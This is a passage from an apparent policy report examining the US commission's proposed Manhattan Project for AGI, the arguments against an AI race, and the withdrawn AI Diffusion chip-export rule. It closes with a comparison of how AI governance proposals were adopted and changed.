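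Kuiken said he had put the idea to the other commissioners, telling them to assume that China might surprise them at any time and not to count on American intelligence agencies to notice that it had pulled ahead. This partly answers Lovely, because if China would hide such a project and coming second would be disastrous, waiting for evidence is a bad policy. But the argument would be just as strong whatever China was doing, and it would support a crash programme in any field where losing would be serious. It also differs from Helberg's statement, which presented the race as a fact. The commission was more careful a year later, when it proposed a national goal for quantum computing in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). It wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" and is probably concealing its most advanced work.

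The interview took place soon after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. Schriver called the timing helpful because the new administration was considering tighter limits on chip exports. DeepSeek's success showed that China was less far behind than many Americans had thought, and the company says openly that it is trying to build AGI, so it is hard to argue that nobody in China was in the race. These facts are much weaker evidence that the Chinese state was running or planning a programme like the one the commission wanted.

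When Axios asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks "along the way" that would have to be confronted. This did not answer the question, because it matters little which government built a system that nobody can control.

Kuiken also explained the comparison in the recommendation's title, saying that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both worked through contracts with industry and that an AGI project would too. That is a fair account of the history, because companies such as DuPont built and ran much of the bomb project. But the government owned the plants and the bombs, whereas under the commission's proposal the contractors might keep the AGI they built and sell the government access to it.

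### Where the idea came from

Many people who work on AI safety suspected that the idea came from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The essay argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. It predicted that the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence in a few years through "The Project". Aschenbrenner imagined a joint effort by AI companies, cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than outright nationalisation. This is close to what Kuiken described. Powerful people read the essay, and Ivanka Trump recommended it publicly that September.

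The timing fits and the proposals are similar, but the documents don't establish a link. The chapter lists a February 2024 hearing, consultations with experts, and open-source research as its sources. The hearing, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), took place on 1 February, four months before the essay appeared, and Helberg co-chaired it. The AI testimony in CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* covered investment, the main institutions behind China's commercial AI, and Chinese AI regulation. The hearing therefore also looks like an unlikely source for the AGI proposal. The essay could have reached the commission later, through the experts it consulted or a commissioner's own reading, but Kuiken told Axios only that the idea was his.

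He could also have found the idea elsewhere. The economist Samuel Hammond had called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in Politico in May 2023, though for a very different purpose. A month before Aschenbrenner's essay, a bipartisan group of senators had urged committees to define AGI and study how likely and how dangerous it was. By then anyone working on technology policy in Washington could have connected AGI and China with the Manhattan Project.

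*Situational Awareness* devotes whole chapters to protecting AI laboratories from Chinese spies and to controlling systems smarter than people, but the recommendation mentions neither subject. If the essay was the source, the commission adopted the idea of a race without the precautions. Aschenbrenner's influence is plausible but unproven, and nobody has identified a paper whose claims the commission relied on, so this is the weakest of the five cases for drawing conclusions about research.

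### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Researchers had studied races to advanced AI for years before the commission made its recommendation, and much of their work was critical of such races. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, published in 2018 by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, warned that merely talking about a race could make other countries feel threatened and start one. It also warned that competitors would neglect safety and that the winner might misuse the power it gained.

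Corentin Katzke and Gideon Futerman developed the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, published within about two months of the commission's report. They argue that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it enough military advantage to defeat any rival, and that governments act rationally and understand this. Without these assumptions, the case for racing is weak. But if both are true, China must see an American project as a threat to its survival as an independent power, and it has strong reasons to stop the project by force before it succeeds. The race also leaves less time to make the system controllable. Even if the United States wins and keeps control, whoever directs the system could become too powerful for courts, elections or Congress to restrain.

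Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, which is easier to escape than the better-known prisoner's dilemma. The difference is in how much a country gains by racing alone. The values below are invented for illustration, and show how good each outcome is for the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

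Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Then:

value of holding back = 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Holding back is better if 4p is greater than 2p + 1, which is true when p is above one half. So the United States should hold back if it is reasonably confident that China will, and inspections or other checks can provide that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, winning alone would be worth more than mutual restraint. If its value were 5 instead of 3, for example, racing would be worth 4p + 1, which is always more than 4p, so racing would be better however confident the United States was that China would hold back. The three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* are reasons to think that the value of winning alone is low.

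The argument is strongest against people who expect a decisive advantage. If being first to AGI would instead bring a large economic and military lead, well short of the ability to defeat China at will, China would have less reason to attack, and the United States would still have a reason to hurry. Kuiken's phrase "perpetual strategic disadvantage" could refer to either kind of lead.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, put more weight on sabotage. None of the three people who wrote it opposed American technological power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the chief executive of Scale AI, which had contracts with the Pentagon. They argued that a Manhattan Project relies on rivals accepting permanent inferiority, or the risk of a catastrophe, without trying to prevent it. A rival could steal information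 about the project, quietly corrupt its training runs, attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, or, as a last resort, bomb them. The project would be difficult to hide because training at this scale needs enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting stand-off, in which each country refrains from an all-out bid for superintelligence because it expects the others to wreck the attempt, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They wanted governments to make the stand-off more stable, for example by making clear what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. They opposed a rush for a monopoly but wanted the United States to compete in other ways, including by making more of its own chips.

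### The case for a state programme

Supporters can reply that companies were already trying to build AGI, some of them openly, so forgoing a government project wouldn't stop the race. On this view, which Aschenbrenner argued at length, the choice is between a race run by businesses with ordinary security and one run by a government with a chain of command, secret networks and its own spies. RAND judged that the strongest protection for model weights would probably require help from national security agencies, which supports part of this argument. A large lead could also make the final stage safer, because a country two years ahead of its rival could stop for six months when something looks wrong and still be ahead.

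The threat of sabotage is also open to doubt. An attack on an American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's atomic bomb programme in the early 1960s, when China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and decided against it. On the other hand, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Governments have sabotaged projects they feared when they thought they could get away with it, so a covert cyberattack is much easier to imagine than an air strike. There is also no obvious moment to act, because AI improves gradually and training a dangerous model looks much like training a useful one.

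The best reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that coming second could be much worse than the table above assumes. The table values that outcome at 0, but if it is as bad as Kuiken thinks, the value might be −10. Holding back would then be worth 14p − 10 instead of 4p, which exceeds 2p + 1 only if p is greater than 11/12. The United States would need to be about 92 per cent sure that China was holding back, and no existing inspection system could provide that certainty. The two countries would still be in a trust dilemma, but in practice they could not achieve the trust required.

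This seems like a strong argument for trying to find out what China is doing and for building ways to verify an agreement. It supports an openly declared race less well, because a Chinese government that watched the United States launch a Manhattan Project would be less likely to hold back, and the American lead that was supposed to buy time for safety would shrink. A supporter who wants the lead to slow down later also needs a plan for slowing down, which the commission didn't propose.

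### What followed by December 2026

The commission appears to have turned to other priorities. *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price* (Price, 2025) describes its 2025 report as "once again" unanimous. In that report, the commission asked Congress for goals in quantum computing and biotechnology, investment in advanced manufacturing and stronger export controls. Its public recommendations on advanced technology included no AGI programme, but one recommendation on technological competition with China is classified, so the commission may have pursued the idea there.

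Schriver and Kuiken, the two commissioners who had defended the Manhattan Project idea to Axios, were chair and vice chair by the time USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) was published on 18 November. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarised the report's 30 recommendations but mentioned nothing like a Manhattan Project. On AI, the commission wanted independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) before organisations use them in sensitive areas, and a national scheme for managing data. In August, Kuiken had called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story.

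The commission's view of the competition had also changed. Its March 2026 paper, *Two Loops*, describes a Chinese strategy of giving away AI models and collecting data from their use in factories. It warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if the United States successfully limited China's computing power for training. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) similarly found Chinese developers competing along other lines, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of government priorities. A crash programme to reach AGI first would do little to counter these efforts. These accounts don't rule out a secret Chinese AGI project, but they fit Lovely's reading of China's aims in 2024 better than Helberg's.

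Congress never created or funded the programme. The closest it came was the defence authorisation act of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. In 2026 Congress focused on other matters. A joint report from two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) examined the spread of cheap Chinese models through the American economy. It found that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a faster American programme might also speed up China's, unless it came with much better security. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same month, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to slow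 down, whereas a national race to AGI would have needed them to speed up.

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It required the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories partly descend from that project, to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models for science and to run agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion and new materials, and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on one of them. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

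The "Super Intelligence Force" followed on 4 October 2026, days after the president and AI executives signed an accord on the safety of the most advanced models. The task force is headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that it would coordinate federal work on AI so that the United States leads, but that the president had not said what powers it would have.

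| | Commission's recommendation | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reach AGI first | Speed up science with AI | Keep the United States ahead in AI |
| Created by | Would need an act of Congress | Executive order | Presidential announcement |
| Money | New multiyear funding, amount unspecified | Depends on the department's appropriations | None announced |
| Companies | Contractors racing to AGI | Partners in scientific research | Groups to consult |
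| DX rating | Yes | No | None announced |

The Genesis Mission resembles the recommendation in its rhetoric and its use of companies, but it applies AI to science and does not aim to reach AGI. The Super Intelligence Force's name suggests a closer match, and an intelligence chief leads it, but the October announcements did not give it a laboratory, a budget or a system to build. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as AI companies, among those the force would consult. By contrast, the original Manhattan Project was kept secret from nearly all of Congress.

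## The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide system of chip limits withdrawn within four months

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published an interim final rule that required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country. The department was trying to preserve the American lead in AI by controlling where in the world anyone could build a large AI data centre. Its earlier chip controls, introduced in October 2022 and later tightened, had concentrated on China and other countries of concern. Companies had until 15 May to comply with the new rule.

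### Three groups of countries

The effect of the licence requirement depended on where the buyer and its parent company were based. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists eighteen allies whose companies could generally keep buying without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Ten were EU members, and the others were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. The existing strict controls on China, Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes stayed in place.

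Every other country was in a middle group. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, pointed out that this group ran from Singapore, which is allowed to buy American F-35 fighter jets, to Yemen. Buyers there could get chips in several ways:

- They could import a small quantity each year without a licence, as long as the exporter told the bureau.
- They could apply for a licence to import more. The bureau would normally approve applications until the country had used up a fixed allowance, and would then refuse them.
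- Companies that owned data centres could apply to become "validated end users". They had to accept strict security conditions, and in return their chips did not count against the country's allowance.

The bureau set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

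989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

Each country in the middle group had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 together:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed imports, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
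| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Because the allowance was measured in computing power, a country that bought newer chips would get fewer of them. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so the same allowance would cover roughly 21,900 of them.

If a country put all 49,900 H100s into one data centre and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 59 days. So the allowance was large enough for a serious national project. But the country would also need those chips for its businesses and for running finished models, and the total would not grow for three years. Every country in the group would have had the same allowance, whether it was as large as India or as small as Iceland.

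Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the eighteen allies could apply for a "universal" approval and then build data centres in most of the world. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with 100,000 H100s could have put only 7,000 of them in Malaysia, while one with a million could have put 70,000 there, more than all the Malaysian buyers who relied on ordinary licences could have obtained together.

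### Controls on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. The law firm Steptoe called these the first export controls on AI model weights. They also covered models that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. The bureau would normally refuse applications for destinations outside the allied group, though companies based in allied countries could store weights in countries in the middle group under strict security conditions.

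The bureau said it did not choose a lower figure because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world, so controlling them would achieve little. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. Stolen weights are also much harder to contain than stolen chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere immediately. The bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

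This control was limited in two ways. It covered only model weights, so people abroad could still use any American model over the internet. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. The effective threshold could therefore rise above 10^26 as open models improved, without new regulation. Neither the 2023 order nor the EU's AI Act had an automatic adjustment of this kind. To apply it, the government would have had to judge which open model was best and how much compute was needed to match it, which nobody had tried to do for a law before.

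### The research behind the rule

The idea of controlling AI through chips was well established by 2025. The 2024 survey *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* had argued that AI chips suit regulation because very few companies can make them, and because governments can detect large clusters, count chips and withhold them from particular users. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* found that the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first, which implied that society would have some time to prepare before others caught up. The bureau gave much the same reason for releasing the technology in stages, writing that this would allow a fuller understanding of each generation's risks before the weights and largest clusters spread.

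Lennart Heim, who worked on both papers and on the defence of compute thresholds, published a long analysis of the rule at RAND the day before it appeared in the Federal Register. In the opening, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, Heim calls compute a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. Heim presents the rule as an attempt to keep American and allied leadership while also managing security risks and spreading useful technology. The analysis explains a finished rule, so it is not evidence that RAND designed it.

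The bureau names no outside study in explaining its reasoning. It cites intelligence assessments, a year of consultation across the government and unnamed "leading AI researchers". It justifies the operators' allowances with an "extensive analysis" of how large training clusters would become, but does not reproduce the analysis. Published research supports the general strategy of controlling chips much better than it supports any particular limit, and the same strategy could have used a cap twice as high or no caps at all.

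Researchers had also done less work on how much AI technology to share with friendly countries than on what to deny China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote a month before the rule that the issue had attracted surprisingly little public attention, although Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were already becoming important customers. It set out three competing visions for American policy, but the department issued the rule before there had been much debate about them.

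### The objections

On 5 January 2025, before the rule was published, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck wrote that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 per cent and hand it to China. That figure is hard to believe, because American buyers alone accounted for far more than a fifth of Nvidia's sales and the rule hardly affected their purchases at home.

Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the rule "sweeping overreach" and said officials had drafted it in secret, according to Fortune (2025). In the same statement, Nvidia argued that the government had been wise not to control sales of mainstream computers in the past. The company had more than 80 per cent of the market for AI graphics chips and earned more from chip sales abroad than at home, so it had much to lose. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar case, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft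 and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule.

Microsoft opposed the rule even though SemiAnalysis counted it, with Google and Amazon, among the main beneficiaries. Percentage limits allow a company with more chips at home to place more abroad, and large companies can more easily meet expensive security conditions. Microsoft could gain an advantage over smaller competitors under the rule and still prefer no limits.

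In Europe the main complaint was that the rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, off the list of exempt allies. Those 17 were in the middle group, along with Switzerland, Israel and Mexico. On the day the rule was announced, two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was no security risk to the United States. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* objected that the rule split the EU's single market, and argued that fixed caps defied market logic and might quickly become obsolete.

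*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the allies to first-class passengers and the middle group to passengers in coach. It also explained that officials might want some limit because, without a rule, cloud companies could put a large share of frontier computing in countries that the United States only partly trusted. These companies build where electricity is cheap, permits are easy to get and governments offer money, and those places may have close ties to Beijing.

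The charge that the limits were arbitrary is stronger for countries than for operators. The bureau intended the operators' allowances to stay about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models, and planned for the allowances to grow eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, or about 2.8-fold a year. The compute used for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, partly because developers were training for longer. If clusters had grown nearly that fast, the allowances would soon have been more than a year behind. The bureau gave no comparable explanation for the country allowance of 790 million TPP, which did not reflect a country's population, economy, or record on smuggling.

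### The defenders' replies

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, replied that the rule would build a trusted network for AI around the world without stifling innovation, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The bureau said the vast majority of AI trade would continue unaffected. It expected companies to file only about 800 additional submissions, which suggests it thought few would need large numbers of chips. But this forecast covered only paperwork, so it didn't address the complaint that the rule would discourage buyers from placing big orders with American firms.

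The defenders' best argument about Chinese competition was that China had few chips to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls for the Trump administration, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Nvidia's chief executive had said that the four largest American cloud companies alone bought 1.3 million of its previous generation of chips in 2024. Some analysts' estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher than Kessler's, but a country that had used up its American allowance in 2025 would still have had trouble finding another 50,000 comparable chips in China. The argument is weaker for 2027 and later, because many customers with nowhere else to buy chips would give Chinese companies a good reason to expand.

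Anthropic wanted parts of the rule to be stricter. In April 2025 it asked the department to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s for small orders, because that many chips were worth about $40 million and a smuggler could split a larger purchase among several companies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Withdrawal

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the withdrawal on 13 May 2025, saying the rule would have harmed innovation, burdened companies and offended second-tier countries. It did not discuss whether the caps were too low or would have reduced smuggling. It promised a replacement rule but gave no date.

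The public comment period was also due to end on 15 May, after the department announced its decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 comments, few for a rule that affected nearly every country. The timing suggests that the comments had little influence, though officials had certainly heard the companies' main objections by other means.

The reasons given for the withdrawal are consistent with both a change of government and a flawed design. Nvidia, Oracle and the Europeans had made most of the same points by mid-January, so the new administration was not responding to new information. But it had allies in the industry and different views on regulation. In his January statement, Finkle had looked forward to a return to the first Trump administration's policies.

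### What followed

On the day of the withdrawal, the bureau also issued guidance warning companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend and other advanced Chinese chips. It warned of possible consequences for using American chips to train or run Chinese AI models, and advised exporters on how to spot diversion. The new administration thus kept the aim of stopping diversion but dropped the limits on quantity.

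The government began to negotiate with individual countries instead of setting uniform caps. That same week, President Trump visited the Gulf, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Most were for data centres that American companies would run, an arrangement the Diffusion Rule would also have made easier. But about a fifth were for the Emirati company G42, so one company might have received twice as many chips in a year as the rule ordinarily allowed a whole country in three. The rule had published its security terms for everyone in advance, but the Emirates would have to negotiate theirs with Washington.

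In July the president signed an order to promote exports of American AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) presented exports as a way to strengthen alliances, spread American standards and reduce other countries' reliance on adversaries' technology. Some AI governance researchers were already recommending something similar, so the new policy had support from the same field as the rule it replaced. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* argued for promoting American AI abroad alongside controls, and a July report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) favoured exporting computing power under American leadership over containing it.

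Policy towards China loosened as well. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing licence applications case by case for sales to China of chips with less than 21,000 TPP and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 in the example above and more memory. A year earlier, the department had tried to ration such chips to Portugal and Switzerland. One condition caps sales of each chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States, so limits on quantity remain in a different form. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, the new exports are also subject to a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips.

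The old caps remained in the export regulations. A copy that CustomsMobile checked in late August 2026 still included instructions for applicants if a country was "subject to a per-country TPP allocation". The formal repeal in November came with a control on rented computing power. This control addresses a weakness in any limit on chip shipments, because a Chinese developer can use chips in Malaysia or Japan without importing them.

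The government also returned to controlling closed models, with a much blunter measure. The Diffusion Rule had restricted only the weights and deliberately left online access alone. On 12 June 2026, the bureau directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their protections against hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality. They argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate AI at home.

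### Smuggling

The bureau had justified the worldwide licence partly by citing reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Later evidence suggests that the problem was large, although estimates of its size are very uncertain. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is nearly three times what the rule would have allowed a country over three years. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

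These figures show why officials wanted to act on third countries, but not that caps would have worked. A cap reduces the number of chips available for diversion by limiting how many can legally enter a country like Malaysia, but it does little to stop someone from reselling the chips that do arrive. The small-order exemption could have made diversion easier if smugglers had set up many companies, each entitled to 1,700 chips a year. The security conditions on approved operators might have helped more, since a company that lost its status would have lost valuable business.

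Before the rule was issued, critics had also questioned whether export controls on chips could work. A September 2024 article in Just Security noted that companies such as Nvidia had redesigned products so that they could keep selling within earlier limits. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, lists smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and lost sales for American firms as continuing problems with the controls. Smuggling began before the Diffusion Rule and has continued since the rule was withdrawn in May 2025, so its persistence is weak evidence about whether the rule would have reduced it.

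### Which objections were tested

The objection about allies was the only one tested directly, because publishing a ranking can offend governments before anyone enforces it. The European Commission protested immediately. But the damage may have been slight, since the US government withdrew the ranking within four months and the caps never limited European buyers.

No country ever reached its limit, so it is unknown whether capped countries would have turned to Chinese suppliers. The best-known case came after the withdrawal, on 19 May 2025, when a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Her office soon retracted the statement. The number of chips was small, and by then Malaysia had no American cap to avoid. Substitution inside China is much better documented. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that month that the company's share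 of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years. But China faced much tighter restrictions than the middle group would have, and its government was spending heavily to develop domestic chips, so Poland or India might have behaved differently.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after the department announced its plan. Rhodium Group thought R1 had dramatically lowered the barrier to spreading AI around the world. Anyone could download the model, so limits on chips and closed weights could not keep it from countries in the middle group. But running a downloaded model for many users still takes chips, and the bureau had aimed its limits at future training clusters far larger than DeepSeek's. R1 therefore tested an assumption behind the rule more than the rule itself. The government could have learned whether the limits slowed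 anyone down only by enforcing them until some country or company wanted more chips than the limits allowed.

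## What the cases share: speed, early warnings and causes of change

Officials acted within a year wherever a detailed proposal had been published. Two of the five ideas had hardly any published proposal before they were adopted. Anthropic adopted its policy a week before METR published a general description of the design, and nobody seems to have publicly suggested the country-by-country chip limits before the Commerce Department issued them. The table counts time from the first publication detailed enough for an official to copy, which is partly a matter of judgement.

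| Case | From detailed proposal to adoption | Built-in means of revision, and its use | Main objection, and when critics raised it | Cause of change | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US compute threshold | Under 4 months | Commerce Department to update it "as needed"; never used | A fixed number ages as algorithms improve; before adoption | New administration | 10^26 in California and New York law |
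| EU compute threshold | 11 months to the law, 5 to the political deal | Commission must amend it when necessary; unused | The same; before adoption | No change yet, though the facts moved as drafters expected | The whole rule, including the number |
| Anthropic's RSP | None | Company can amend it; eight revisions | Careful developers fall behind careless ones; in general terms by 2018, from METR a week after adoption | Mostly design flaws, partly worse prospects for regulation | Existing safeguards and published frameworks, but not the implied promise to pause |
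| Manhattan Project for AGI | 5 months, if *Situational Awareness* was the source | A new report every year; no public repeat of the idea | A declared race provokes rivals and crowds out safety; by 2018 | None, because nobody carried it out | The historical comparison, in the Genesis Mission |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No published proposal for the caps; 11 months after the main survey of compute governance | Public comments; department announced the withdrawal before they closed | Buyers turn to China and allies take offence; days before adoption | New administration, which also cited design flaws | Worldwide reach of controls on foreign-made chips |

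### Different kinds of change

These five cases have too little in common to be grouped together as failures. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would have happened if the same people had stayed in charge. President Biden's officials would almost certainly have kept the reporting order in January 2025, even if they later changed its numerical threshold. They might have softened the Diffusion Rule under pressure from Nvidia and the Europeans, but it is hard to imagine them dropping it before companies had to comply.

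The same institutions stayed in charge in Brussels and at Anthropic. The Commission did not update a number it had a duty to keep current, while Anthropic removed a promise that many people had taken to be firm. The recommendation on AGI doesn't fit this comparison because there was never a programme to keep or cancel.

Anthropic's reversal is therefore the only one in which an organisation ran its own policy for years, recorded what had gone wrong and changed the policy for those reasons. Anthropic has still held models back since dropping the rule. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported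 that the delay is six weeks and that the company may extend it in January. No rule committed Anthropic to this pause, so the company can also choose to end it.

In every case, somebody put the main objection in writing before adoption or within days of it. These early warnings are less damning than they look, because almost any policy with real consequences attracts objections, and anyone who collects policies that ran into trouble will find people who predicted it. Nobody has counted the equally well-argued warnings that proved wrong about other policies.

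The early warnings vary in how well they match what happened later. Critics of the US threshold warned that its number would become outdated, but the rule ended because of an election. The EU's number did become outdated, but this led to no change. Critics of the AGI recommendation warned that it might provoke China, which nobody can check without a programme. The objections to the Diffusion Rule match the reasons the new administration gave for dropping it, but that administration also had other grounds. Only in Anthropic's case did a problem on record in 2023 clearly help bring about the change. Even there, hardly anyone had foreseen the long period in which tests could neither establish a danger nor rule it out.

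### Why officials acted so quickly

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why governments ignore an idea for years and then adopt it within months. Officials learn of problems through events and the news. Specialists work out proposals at their own pace, often with no crisis in mind. Political will depends on things like elections and the public mood. Policy changes when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Because these windows close quickly, officials tend to adopt a proposal that already exists.

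The months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 suggest that public attention alone was not enough to produce a rule for large models quickly. The Council settled its position on the AI Act within days of the release, without a compute threshold. Legislators were clearly aware of the problem, since CERRE attributes the Act's separate regime for general-purpose models to the arrival of ChatGPT and similar models during the negotiations. But a specific compute threshold was not published until July 2023, seven months after the release. Compute thresholds were then included in an executive order less than four months later and in the EU deal after five months.

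Anthropic's policy, President Biden's order and the EU deal all came within 80 days, between 19 September and 8 December 2023. Deadlines probably helped. The order came out two days before a British summit on AI safety opened, and Spain's presidency of the EU Council was due to end on 31 December, with European elections the following June. Attention came first, the proposal followed after a delay, and adoption came soon after that, which fits Kingdon's account well.

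The later cases fit the pattern less closely. The Diffusion Rule had its own deadline, the end of the administration that wrote it. There was a proposal for the AGI programme and much concern about China, but Congress showed no willingness to fund it. The commission could still recommend the programme because making a recommendation requires almost no funding.

Kingdon's account is also easy to fit to events afterwards, since the main evidence that a window was open is usually that a policy was adopted. Holden Karnofsky's recollection that companies adopted their policies when the prospects for regulation were near their peak provides some separate evidence for 2023. California is evidence against a strict version of the account, because Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025, when the federal government had already lost interest. California may have had its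 own window, but the idea explains less as more windows are allowed.

A prediction made in advance would be a better test, and one can be made at the end of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. The summer's hacking incidents had given lawmakers a visible problem to address. If Kingdon was right, Congress will either act fairly soon, borrowing heavily from published proposals, or miss the opportunity.

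#### A shortage of alternatives

Officials may also have adopted compute thresholds because they had few alternatives. In 2023 tests of dangerous capabilities were immature, as METR admitted. Hooker did not publish her relative threshold until July 2024, and it was 2025 when Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. A threshold that declines by formula was suggested in July 2023, but only in an appendix, and a drafter would have had to work out the formula. EU negotiators did have another measure, the number of business users, but gave it less weight.

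A scarcity of options does not seem to be the whole explanation. Later legislators in California and New York had more options, but they kept 10^26 and added a revenue test. The number may work tolerably well, or legislators may find it easier to copy a figure from an existing law than to defend a new one.

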